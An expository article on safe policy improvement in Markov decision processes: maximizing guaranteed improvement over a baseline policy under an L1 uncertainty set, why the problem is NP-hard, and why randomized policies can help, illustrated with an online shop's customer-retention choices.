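# Minimizing Robust Regret Against a Baseline Policy, and Why It Is NP-hard

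## Improving on a policy in use when the model is uncertain

Robust baseline regret minimization improves a decision policy already in use when data are limited and the model of the environment is wrong, but within a known margin. It looks for a new policy with the largest possible advantage over the old one in the least favorable model consistent with the data, comparing both policies under that same model. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) introduced this objective and proved that optimizing it is NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast algorithm is likely to solve every case exactly.

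An organization such as a hospital, investment fund or online business follows some strategy, collects data while following it, and at some point considers a change. Its manager will not usually deploy an untested strategy without some assurance that it performs at least as well as the current one.

Suppose an online shop sorts its customers into ten states, based on five levels of activity on the site and whether the customer is satisfied. Each week it chooses one of four actions for each customer: do nothing, send an email, offer a discount or phone. It currently emails dissatisfied customers. Some staff believe phoning would keep more of them, but the shop has made very few calls, so it has little data on their effect.

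### The decision problem

The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s'|s,a) that the next state is s', a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the shop, r(s,a) is the week's profit from a customer minus the cost of the email, discount or call. The discount factor makes later money count for less. At γ = 0.95, a dollar ten weeks away counts for about 60 cents.

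A deterministic policy assigns one action to every state. With ten states and four actions, the shop has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies. A randomized policy assigns probabilities to the actions instead. For example, the shop might phone 30% of the customers in some state and send the other 70% a discount. Randomizing can be awkward to defend in practice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the example of medical treatment, where it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator.

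The return of a policy π under a model P is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

ρ(π, P) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ].

If the shop knew P, it could find a policy with the highest return by solving a standard linear program. At least one optimal policy is always deterministic.

The baseline policy, π_B, is the policy now in use, and P* denotes the true transition probabilities. A new policy π is safe if ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π_B, P*). The shop does not know P*, but it has an estimate, P̂, based on counts. If 312 of 1,000 dissatisfied customers who received an email were satisfied a week later, the estimated probability is 0.312. Petrik and colleagues point out that a policy optimized as if P̂ were the truth is not guaranteed to be safe. The optimizer selects the actions that look best under P̂, and an action with ten observations can easily look best by luck.

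### Building the uncertainty set from counts

The shop can work out how far off P̂ might be. The usual measure is the L1 distance between two probability distributions, which is the sum over all outcomes of the absolute difference in probability. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no outcome in common. Half the L1 distance is the amount of probability that must move between outcomes to turn one distribution into the other.

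The error function e(s,a) is an upper bound on the L1 distance between P̂(·|s,a) and P*(·|s,a). The uncertainty set Ξ then contains every model ξ that stays within e(s,a) of the estimate at every state-action pair. If N(s,a) is the number of times the data show action a in state s, and δ is the chance of error that the shop will tolerate, Petrik and colleagues set

e(s,a) = √( (2 / N(s,a)) · log( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ),

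where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and the logarithm is natural.

The formula takes two steps to derive. The first uses a bound that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published in 2003, and which Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) restate in a slightly sharper form in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*. For n independent samples from a distribution over k outcomes, the probability that the observed frequencies lie at L1 distance ε or more from the true probabilities is at most (2^k − 2) · exp(−nε²/2). The factor 2^k − 2 is the number of sets of outcomes, excluding the empty set and the full set. The L1 distance is twice the largest gap, over all these sets, between observed frequency and true probability, and for any one set the chance of a gap of ε/2 or more is at most exp(−nε²/2).

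That covers a single state-action pair, and the shop has 40. The second step extends the guarantee to all of them with a union bound. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the shop gives each pair an error allowance of δ/(|S||A|), sets 2^|S| · exp(−N(s,a) e²/2) equal to that allowance, and solves for e. The allowances add up to δ, so Ξ contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, anything the shop can establish for every model in Ξ also holds for the real customers.

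With ten states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm comes to about 13.6, which gives these values:

| Samples per pair | e(s,a) | Probability that may be misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.165 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.052 | 0.026 |

Ten samples barely constrain the distribution, because the error bound is then close to 2, the largest possible distance. With six or fewer, the bound exceeds 2 and rules out no distribution. Halving the bound takes four times the data. Extra confidence requires little more data. With 1,000 samples, lowering δ tenfold, to 0.005, raises the bound only from 0.165 to 0.178. Adding states has a larger effect, and with twenty states at the original δ, the bound for 1,000 samples is 0.206.

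The bound is conservative, and Mardia and colleagues prove tighter ones for distributions with many possible outcomes. The error function also need not come from such a formula. For example, a shop that knows customers never climb four levels of activity in a week can rule those transitions out by hand.

For policy improvement, though, the most important property of e(s,a) is how much it varies across states and actions. The baseline policy usually produced the data, which is why part of the literature calls it the behavior policy. The shop has sent thousands of emails to dissatisfied customers and phoned perhaps a dozen, so it knows the effects of emailing fairly well but knows little about the effects of phoning. For an action that it has never tried in some state, N(s,a) is zero and the only justified value of e(s,a) is 2. A sensible method would change the baseline policy only where there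 is enough data.

### Nature, and how freely it can choose

A robust MDP is an MDP with an uncertainty set in place of a single transition model. The usual way to reason about one is to imagine an opponent, by convention "nature", who sees the chosen policy and then picks the worst model in the set. The standard problem is to find the policy that does best against this opponent:

maximize over π the minimum over ξ in Ξ of ρ(π, ξ).

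Nature picks once, and its choice applies on every visit to a state. Treating nature as an opponent is a way to compute what a policy is sure to achieve, and it doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

The difficulty of that computation depends on whether the transition probabilities of each state-action pair can vary independently of the others. Suppose the shop is about to lose a customer and can either offer a discount or phone. Keeping the customer is worth 1, losing them is worth 0, and the process ends with either outcome. The discount keeps the customer with probability p, and the call does so with probability q.

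Under independent uncertainty, p and q each have their own range, and the value of one does not limit the value of the other. If both ranges run from 0 to 1, both probabilities are 0 in the worst case, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. Such an uncertainty set is called (s,a)-rectangular because it is a product of separate sets, one per state-action pair, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. The set Ξ that the shop built from its counts is (s,a)-rectangular, since each of its constraints involves only one pair.

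Now suppose every such customer responds to exactly one of the two, price or attention, and the shop does not know the share p who respond to price. Then q = 1 − p, so one number fixes the transitions of both actions. Uncertainty coupled within a state in this way is called s-rectangular. The worst case is p = 0 if the shop always offers the discount and p = 1 if it always phones. But a shop that flips a fair coin to choose between them keeps half its customers whatever p is. Grand-Clément builds a very similar example with a good state, a bad state and a single unknown p.

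Coupling can also extend across states. Suppose the share p is the same among new and long-standing customers, and the shop is equally likely to face either. If it offers new customers the discount and phones long-standing ones, its return is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is one half for every p, and it no longer needs to toss a coin. The return would fall to zero if p were 0 among new customers and 1 among long-standing ones, but the shared p rules this out.

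So coupling ties nature's hands, and the guarantees get better. The price is computational. When uncertainty is independent, nature's problem splits into small separate pieces, and the best achievable worst-case value v(s) from each state satisfies

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · min over ξ(·|s,a) of Σ ξ(s'|s,a) v(s') ].

For an L1 set, the inner minimum is reached by moving up to e(s,a)/2 of probability from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest. Starting from any guess at v, each application of the right-hand side multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Once the values converge, a deterministic policy suffices.

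### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. For a robust MDP, this length depends on the number of states and actions, the constraints that describe the uncertainty set, and how many digits the numbers have. Trying every deterministic policy takes more than polynomial time, because each state added to the shop's model multiplies its million policies by four.

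Maximizing worst-case return under independent uncertainty can be done in polynomial time, at least for a fixed discount factor γ. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) proves this for every independent uncertainty set described by linear inequalities, including L1 sets. The algorithm computes the current policy's worst-case value with a linear program, switches to better actions, and repeats until there are none. For a problem of the shop's size, the bound on the number of rounds is about 46,000 with γ = 0.95 and about 276,000 with γ = 0.99. Because the bound grows this way, the result requires γ to be fixed. If γ is part of the input, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, and finding one would also settle a long-standing open question about parity games, a kind of infinite two-player game on a graph. For fixed γ and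 L1 sets, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) improves earlier bounds on the number of arithmetic operations. These bounds depend on the size of the problem and not on how many digits its numbers have.

Coupling within a state already complicates the problem. Repeated updating still works if the set is convex, but Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and whole-number rewards in which the best policy takes one action with irrational probability √3 − 1.

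To argue that a problem is *not* tractable, one compares it with problems that have resisted everybody. The classic one is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b),

which Petrik and colleagues use as their own illustration. Each letter is true or false, and the question is whether some assignment makes the whole formula true. Here it is enough to make b true, and 12 of the 16 assignments work. A formula with 100 letters has about 10³⁰ assignments, and when its clauses pull against one another there may be no obvious place to start. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT.

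Checking a proposed answer, by contrast, is easy, because one only has to substitute the values and compute the result. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Adding a threshold turns an optimization problem into a yes-or-no question. For example, "Does some policy have a worst-case return of at least κ?" is in NP under independent uncertainty, because the policy serves as the proof and Suilen and Pérez show how to evaluate it quickly. Every yes-or-no question that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer is also in NP. Whether every question in NP has such an algorithm is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

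The class coNP consists of yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have short proofs, whereas in NP the "yes" answers do. "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is in coNP, because one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". Questions about guarantees tend to have this form. If the shop asks whether the new policy does at least as well as the old one in every model in Ξ, a single model in which it does worse proves that the answer is "no", provided that the model has a short description.

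A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time recipe that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. Given such a recipe, a fast algorithm for Y would give a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. It is easy to get the direction backwards: to show that a new problem is hard, one translates SAT *into* it. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT has this property, and since reductions chain together, one reduction from SAT, or from any other NP-hard problem, is enough. (The label concerns the hardest instances. Plenty of individual ones may be quick to solve.)

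Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues to give a reduction that also shows the effect of coupling. It starts from the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether, given n towns and some one-way roads, there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state with only one action, so there is nothing to decide. A traveler starts at home and collects a reward of 1 for every step spent there and 0 elsewhere. Nature chooses the probabilities of taking each road out of each town, with the extra constraint that the probabilities on the roads *into* each town must also sum to 1.

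Nature minimizes the return by keeping the traveler away from home. The extra constraint stops it from trapping the traveler elsewhere and limits the average time between visits home to at most n steps. The return therefore can't be lower than 1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ), and nature can reach this bound exactly when a full round trip exists. So a fast method for computing this one policy's worst-case return would also quickly determine whether the roads allow the trip.

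The proof relies on the constraint on incoming roads, which couples every state with every other. When uncertainty is independent across states, the same evaluation takes polynomial time. But Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that computing the worst-case difference between two given policies is coNP-hard even when uncertainty is independent.

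## Comparing two policies under the same model

That worst-case difference is the quantity that Petrik and colleagues want to make as large as possible. Their objective is to

maximize over π the minimum over ξ in Ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ].

The shop proposes a policy π, nature picks the model in which π compares worst with the baseline, and both policies earn their returns in that model. The inner minimum is the guaranteed improvement of π, because π earns at least that much more than the baseline in every model in Ξ. If it is negative, π earns less than the baseline in some model. The robust baseline regret is the negative of the guaranteed improvement, so minimizing the regret is the same problem as maximizing the improvement.

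Subtracting the baseline's return changes which model nature chooses. In the standard robust problem, nature chooses a model in which π earns little, such as one in which customers leave whatever the shop does. But that model is just as bad for the baseline, so the difference between the two policies is close to zero. Nature now has to choose a model in which the shop would have earned more by keeping the baseline.

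### Why the result is safe

Let π_S be a policy that attains the maximum. The baseline is one of the policies the shop can choose, and its improvement over itself is zero, so the maximum is never negative. Since the true model P* lies in Ξ,

ρ(π_S, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) ≥ min over ξ in Ξ of [ ρ(π_S, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] ≥ 0,

and π_S is safe. The same argument covers any policy whose guaranteed improvement is zero or more, so a shop that can't find the best policy can still find a safe one.

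When Ξ is built from data, it may not contain P*, so the safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, the procedure would leave at most about 5 shops in 100 with a worse policy than they had before. Whether Ξ contains P* depends only on the data, so the shop can compare a million deterministic policies, and all the randomized ones, without raising the 5% chance of error. Separate statistical tests of a million policies would need a correction for the number of tests.

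The guarantee covers only expected return, so a safe policy can still have a bad month or lose individual customers whom the old one would have kept.

### Bounding each policy separately

A more familiar approach is to make a pessimistic estimate for the new policy and an optimistic one for the old policy, and to switch only if the first is higher:

min over ξ in Ξ of ρ(π, ξ) > max over ξ in Ξ of ρ(π_B, ξ).

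Petrik and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this separate-bounds test. The algorithm first solves the standard robust MDP to find the policy π₀ with the highest worst-case return. It then outputs π₀ if π₀ passes the test, and the baseline otherwise. The right-hand side of the test doesn't depend on the new policy, so if π₀ fails, every other policy would fail too.

The algorithm is also safe. If π₀ passes, its worst-case return exceeds the baseline's best-case return, so its true return must exceed the baseline's true return. The algorithm is much easier to run because each side of the test takes polynomial time to compute under independent uncertainty and with a fixed discount factor. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use a model-free form of the test, which requires a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return to reach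 a chosen floor, in practice an estimate of the old policy's return. A reward-adjusted method, which lowers each reward in proportion to e(s,a), is even more cautious because its estimate of a policy's return never exceeds the worst-case return.

The price of the separate bounds is that they reject some policies that are certain to be better. In any model ξ, the new policy earns at least its worst-case return and the baseline earns at most its best-case return. Therefore

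min over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] ≥ min over ξ of ρ(π, ξ) − max over ξ of ρ(π_B, ξ).

The left-hand side is the guaranteed improvement, and the right-hand side is the margin by which π passes or fails the test. A policy that passes therefore has a positive guaranteed improvement. A policy can also fail the test and still have a positive guaranteed improvement, because the two terms on the right usually come from different models, even though both policies will face the same model.

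The clearest case is comparing the baseline with itself. Suppose the data are consistent with the shop's current policy being worth anything from $40 to $50 per customer. Its improvement over itself is zero in every model. But the test compares its worst case, $40, with its best case, $50, so the shop would reject an exact copy of the policy it already uses. This happens whenever the baseline's return is uncertain.

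The width of that range also limits how large an improvement the test can miss. If a policy earns at least $11 more than the baseline in every model, its worst-case return is at least $40 + $11 = $51, so it passes. A policy with a guaranteed improvement of less than $10 may fail.

The two comparisons can also agree exactly. Engelen and colleagues point out that the inequality above becomes an equality if uncertainty is independent and the two policies share no state-action pair with uncertain transitions. A single model can then be the worst case for the new policy and the best case for the old one, because the two policies depend on different uncertain transitions. A shop that replaced every email with a phone call would gain nothing from the same-model comparison if emails and calls were its only uncertain actions. The comparison helps when the new policy keeps part of the old one, for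 example when the shop changes how it treats its most active customers but still emails the dissatisfied ones.

### An uncertain outcome that both policies share

Petrik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has two states. In the first state there is no uncertainty, and the optimal policy earns 1 more than the baseline. Both policies then move to the second state, where they take the same action. Its outcome is uncertain and adds either +10 or −10 to the return. (The rewards in the paper are ±10/γ, so that they are worth exactly 10 after one step of discounting.)

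| Outcome in the second state | Baseline | Optimal policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| −10 | −10 | −9 | 1 |

The separate-bounds test rejects the optimal policy because its worst case, −9, is below the baseline's best case, +10. But under the same model, the optimal policy is better by exactly 1 whichever outcome occurs. Similarly, a bathroom scale that may be off by up to 10 kilos can still show which of two people is heavier, as long as the error is the same both times.

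More generally, suppose the certain gain is g and the uncertain outcome is ±M. The new policy's worst case is g − M and the baseline's best case is M, so the test accepts the new policy only if g > 2M, even though the guaranteed improvement is g whatever M is. With g = 1 and M = 1,000,000, the test misses a gain that is trivial compared with the amounts at stake. With g = 1 and M = 0.5, the missed gain is as large as the whole range of the baseline's possible returns. Multiplying every reward by a thousand raises the missed gain to 1,000, so the missed gain has no upper limit in absolute terms.

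More data would help the test, but the amount needed may be large. Suppose the second state leads to +10 with some probability p and to −10 otherwise, and that the estimate of p is close to one half. An L1 error bound of e allows p to be off by e/2 in either direction, which changes the return by up to 10e. The baseline's range is then 20e wide, so the test accepts a gain of 1 only once e is below 0.05. With the error function of the shop's ten-state model, that takes about 10,900 observations of an action on which the two policies agree, while the same-model comparison needs none. If the outcomes were ±100, the test would need about 1.1 million.

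A NIPS 2016 reviewer of the paper by Petrik and colleagues called separate bounds "a very punishing formulation" and thought that in some domains no number of samples would be enough. The second claim is too strong if the error comes only from sampling, because the bounds tighten as samples are added and any real gain eventually passes the test. But it can be true if some of the error remains however many samples are collected, for instance because the model leaves out something that affects customers.

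The uncertainty cancels completely in the example only because both policies always reach the second state. Suppose the baseline reached it only nine times out of ten, and earned nothing more the other times. The uncertain outcome would contribute ±10 to the new policy's return and ±9 to the baseline's. The difference between the returns would be 2 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, so the guaranteed improvement would fall from 1 to 0. If the baseline reached the second state eight times out of ten, the guaranteed improvement would be −1, and switching would no longer be safe. So an uncertain action that both policies share can still affect the comparison if one policy reaches the state where it's used more often than the other.

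This is why the shop can't compare actions one state at a time. A discount that looks harmless on its own may bring many more customers into a state that the shop knows little about. The objective accounts for such effects and still lets the shop change its policy in some states and keep it in others, whereas the accept-or-reject algorithm can only return the whole of π₀ or the whole baseline.

### Regret against the best policy

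Most work on regret in uncertain MDPs uses a different comparison. It measures how far a policy falls short of whichever policy would have been best had the model been known:

max over ξ in Ξ of [ max over π′ of ρ(π′, ξ) − ρ(π, ξ) ].

The policy π′ can change with the model, but π must be chosen in advance. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) studied this gap for problems with unknown rewards and proved that minimizing its worst case is NP-hard. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) extended the approach to unknown transitions. Their method samples complete models and searches for one policy with a small worst shortfall across the sample. *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017)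 credits the general idea to a 1954 work by the statistician Leonard Savage.

To see how the objectives differ, suppose the shop has narrowed the possibilities to two models. Customers respond well to personal contact in model 1 and poorly in model 2. The shop must choose one of four policies and can't randomize among them. Returns are in dollars per customer.

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst-case return | Guaranteed improvement | Regret against the best policy |
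|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email dissatisfied customers (baseline) | 50 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Baseline, plus discounts for inactive customers | 54 | 44 | 44 | 4 | 36 |
| Phone dissatisfied customers | 90 | 38 | 38 | −2 | 7 |
| Discounts for everyone | 45 | 45 | 45 | −5 | 45 |

If the shop maximizes its worst-case return, it gives everyone a discount. That earns $45 in either model, which in model 1 is $5 less than the shop earns now. If it maximizes guaranteed improvement, it keeps the emails and adds discounts for inactive customers, which gains $4 in both models. If it minimizes regret against the best policy, it phones. Phoning is the best policy in model 1, but in model 2 it earns $7 less than the best policy and $2 less than the baseline. Under the separate-bounds test, the shop changes nothing, because no policy has a worst-case return above $50.

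Phoning may well be the right choice for a manager who thinks the two models are about equally likely, since it risks $2 to gain $40. But it isn't safe in the sense used here, so a manager who has promised not to make things worse can't choose it.

A policy's regret against the baseline is never more than its regret against the best policy, because the baseline is one of the policies that π′ can be. The 7 in the table therefore means that phoning can't cost the shop more than $7 compared with emailing. Such a bound is usually above zero, because zero regret against the best policy requires a single policy that is optimal in every model, and there is seldom one. The shop can always get zero regret against the baseline by keeping the baseline policy.

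### What each comparison is for

Regret against the best policy suits a planner who has no existing policy to protect and wants to do reasonably well whichever model is true. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of medical treatment, where patients respond differently for unknown reasons and regulators must examine a policy before anyone uses it. They prefer this regret to worst-case return because planning for the worst case can give policies that do poorly in most of the possible models. This happens partly because some models are bad for every policy, and worst-case return gives those models the most weight. Subtracting the best achievable return removes that effect, much as subtracting the baseline's return does.

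Rigter and colleagues also present an algorithm that they say minimizes this regret exactly and efficiently when uncertainty is independent. Engelen and colleagues have since proved the problem NP-hard under independent uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. A likely weak point is that the algorithm allows the worst-case model to change at every step, although the shortfall at each step depends on which policy is best for the model as a whole.

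Engineers who design automatic controllers make the same kind of comparison but use the word "baseline" differently. In *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (Liu and Seiler, 2025), the baseline is an ideal controller that nobody could build, because it knows the system's true parameters and all future disturbances. In robust baseline regret, the baseline is a policy already in use.

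This makes the comparison with a baseline policy useful to an organization that has to justify a change. But doing at least as well as a bad policy may not be worth much, and the guarantee covers only the difference between the two returns, not their level. In the ±10 example, the new policy is certain to beat the old one but may still lose 9. If a loss of 9 would bankrupt the business, the business also needs a minimum on the worst-case return.

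A poor baseline can also make it harder to find a better policy. Engelen and colleagues describe an actuator, a device that moves part of a machine, which slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. The operator can set it to compensate for a slip of c, where c is a multiple of 1/8, and it then works with probability 1 − (p − c)². To minimize regret against the best policy, the operator chooses c = 1/2, which gives a probability of success never more than 1/4 below the best possible.

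Suppose the current setting is c = 0. It always works when p = 0 and never works when p = 1. The setting 1/2 is better for every p above 1/4, and at p = 1 it works three times out of four. But if p = 0, every other setting does worse than the current one, and so does any random mixture of settings. As long as the operator can't rule out p = 0, the largest guaranteed improvement is zero, and only keeping the current setting achieves it.

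Better data would let the operator change the setting, but not by much. If measurements ruled out every slip below 1/4, a setting of 1/4 would give the largest guaranteed improvement, which is 1/16. Minimizing regret against the best policy over the same range would instead give a setting of 5/8.

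## Why the best policy may randomize, and how much it can lose

The actuator's operator gains nothing by randomizing between settings, but in some other problems only a randomized policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline. Petrik and colleagues prove this with a small example, which the online shop can illustrate.

Suppose the shop has just started selling in a new country. It emails each dissatisfied customer there and does nothing more. It earns 2 from a customer who replies and 1 from a customer who doesn't. By phoning the customers who reply, it could earn 3 from each. It could instead skip the email and offer a discount, which earns 2 per customer for certain. The shop doesn't know whether customers will reply to emails. In model 1 they all do, and in model 2 none do.

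| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Gain in model 1 | Gain in model 2 | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email only (baseline) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email, then phone those who reply | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discount | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even random mixture of the last two | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither new deterministic policy guarantees any improvement, because each gains nothing in one of the two models. But if the shop tosses a fair coin for each customer, it gains 1/2 on average in both.

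### Hedging as a game

The two columns of gains form a matrix game. The shop picks a row, nature picks a column, and the entry is what the shop gains. Nature's choice can depend on the shop's probabilities but not on the outcome of each random draw. If the shop sends the email with probability x, it gains x in model 1 and 1 − x in model 2. Its guaranteed improvement is the smaller of the two, which is largest at x = 1/2.

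No policy can guarantee a gain of more than 1/2, because if the two models were equally likely, the shop would gain 1/2 on average whatever x was. Its worst case can't be better than its average. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same reasoning to larger problems by treating a randomized policy as a probability distribution over deterministic ones.

Randomizing helps only when different models are worst for different policies. If a single model were worst for every deterministic policy, a mixture's gain in that model would be an average of their worst-case gains, which can't exceed the largest. Regret against the best policy follows a similar pattern. For the choice of whether to treat a patient, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds that the best policy by this measure randomizes when the data don't determine whether the treatment helps or harms,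 and is deterministic otherwise.

The probabilities don't have to be equal. If emailing and phoning gained 9 in model 1 instead of 1, the shop would email only 10% of the customers and gain 0.9 in either model. If the process can return to the same state, the gains are no longer proportional to x, and the balance point is harder to find. For regret against the best policy, Engelen and colleagues build small problems in which the balance point involves a square root.

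Randomizing helps here even though only one transition is uncertain. With a single uncertain transition, the uncertainty is independent, so a deterministic policy would be enough to maximize worst-case return. In the example, that policy is the discount, which earns 2 in the worst case.

Subtracting the baseline's return changes this. The discount's return is certain, but its gain over the baseline depends on whether customers reply to emails, because the baseline sends emails. That unknown therefore moves the two actions' gains in opposite directions, so the objective can couple the actions even when the uncertainty set does not.

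If only a share p of the customers reply, the even mixture still gains 1/2, as in the earlier coin-toss example. But the coin toss must be independent of who replies. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann make this a condition in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, where they study how random decisions can outperform deterministic ones. Suppose half the customers would reply, and the shop's staff decide who gets what. If they happen to email the customers who wouldn't reply and offer discounts to those who would, the shop earns 1 from the first group and 2 from the second, the same as the baseline, so it gains nothing.

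A shop that remembers past results could also learn which model is true by emailing a few customers and waiting. Grand-Clément works out a similar problem with two possible models, in which a policy that ignores the past can guarantee only half the highest possible return, or 2.37 out of 4.74 when γ = 0.9. A policy that tries one action at random and then keeps whichever action the result shows is better guarantees 4.29. This advantage disappears if nature can also choose any p between 0 and 1, because at p = 1/2 both actions do equally well and there is nothing useful to learn. Petrik and colleagues consider only policies without memory.

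### What a deterministic policy gives up

Petrik and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from the example. Their Theorem 3 states that no constant c satisfies

best guaranteed improvement of any policy ≤ c · best guaranteed improvement of a deterministic policy

in every problem. In the example, this would require 1/2 ≤ c · 0, which is false for every c.

A NIPS 2016 reviewer of Petrik and colleagues' paper asked why they compared the randomized and deterministic guarantees by their ratio instead of their difference, which would have led to a different conclusion. The question is fair, since the ratio in the example is unbounded only because the best deterministic guarantee is zero. The theorem doesn't depend on an exact zero, but the ratio is very sensitive to gains unrelated to the decision.

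Suppose the shop can also save 0.01 per customer on packaging, whichever policy it chooses. The best deterministic policy then guarantees 0.01 and the mixture guarantees 0.51, 51 times as much. If the saving is 5 instead, the guarantees are 5 and 5.5, a ratio of only 1.1. The ratio grows without bound as the saving shrinks toward zero, so the theorem still holds. But the difference between the guarantees is always 1/2, which is how much a manager gives up by refusing to randomize.

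Using only deterministic policies can lose most of the available gain, though never more than the largest possible gap between two returns. Suppose there are ten models and ten actions, and each action gains 0 in a different model and 1 in the other nine. Choosing uniformly at random among the ten actions guarantees an expected gain of 0.9, while any single action guarantees only 0.

Researchers often accept this loss to keep the policy simple. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) studies regret against the best policy and considers only deterministic policies. Rigter and colleagues note that minimizing this kind of regret generally requires randomizing. They also note that excluding randomized policies has a benefit, because an integer program can then find the best deterministic policy exactly for a finite sample of models.

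### Loss against the true optimum

A safe policy may still be much worse than the best one. Let π* be the optimal policy under the true model P*, and define the loss of a policy π as

Φ(π) = ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π, P*).

Nobody can calculate this loss without knowing P*, but Petrik and colleagues bound it for the policy π_S that maximizes guaranteed improvement. In their Theorem 5, R_max is the largest absolute reward and ē(π) is an average model error for policy π:

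Φ(π_S) ≤ min { 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² · [ ē(π*) + ē(π_B) ], Φ(π_B) }.

The second term in the minimum restates safety: π_S never loses more than the baseline does. The first term shrinks as the data improve.

The average error ē(π), which the paper writes as a weighted norm, is

ē(π) = Σ over s of u(s) · e(s, π(s)), where u(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ over t of γᵗ · Pr(s_t = s).

The weight u(s) is the discounted share of time that π spends in state s under the true model. With γ = 0.9, the first week counts for 10% of the total, the second for 9% and the third for 8.1%. If π randomizes, e(s, π(s)) is the average error of the actions it takes in s. Actions that π never takes don't count, so if π_B never phones, ē(π_B) can be small even when the shop knows nothing about phoning.

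### The proof

The proof begins by bounding how much a policy's return can change when another model ξ in the uncertainty set replaces P*. If customers follow P* up to some week and ξ from then on, postponing the switch by one week changes the model for a single transition. This changes the return by at most γ times the L1 distance between the two models' distributions for that transition, times the largest absolute value of future returns, R_max/(1 − γ).

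Both P* and ξ lie within e(s,a) of the estimate P̂, so they are at most 2e(s,a) apart. The effect of one week's postponement is therefore at most 2γR_max · e(s,a)/(1 − γ), discounted to the present. Postponing the switch again and again turns ξ into P*. The discount factors for all the weeks add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives

|ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π, ξ)| ≤ 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² · ē(π).

The rest of the proof compares π_S with π* by way of the baseline. The loss of π_S is the baseline's loss minus whatever π_S gains over the baseline in the true model. That gain is at least the guaranteed improvement of π_S, so

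Φ(π_S) ≤ Φ(π_B) − min over ξ of [ ρ(π_S, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ].

The next step replaces π_S with π* inside the minimum:

Φ(π_S) ≤ Φ(π_B) − min over ξ of [ ρ(π*, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ].

The inequality in this step would hold with any policy in place of π*. By definition, π_S has the largest guaranteed improvement of all policies, so subtracting another policy's guaranteed improvement instead leaves the same or a larger result. The reviewer who asked about ratios also questioned this step because π* is optimal only for P*, but the step doesn't use the optimality of π*.

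The proof then lets nature choose a separate model for each policy:

Φ(π_S) ≤ Φ(π_B) − min over ξ of ρ(π*, ξ) + max over ξ of ρ(π_B, ξ).

Since Φ(π_B) = ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*), the right-hand side is the most that the return of π* can fall when the model changes, plus the most that the baseline's return can rise. Applying the earlier bound to each term completes the proof.

### How much data the bound needs

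With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² is 180. But returns lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. The first term of the bound is therefore useful only if the two average errors add up to less than 20/180, or about 0.11. In general, this threshold is (1 − γ)/γ.

The error formula turns this into a number of samples. The table assumes the shop's ten states and four actions, δ = 0.05, and the same error for every state-action pair that either policy uses.

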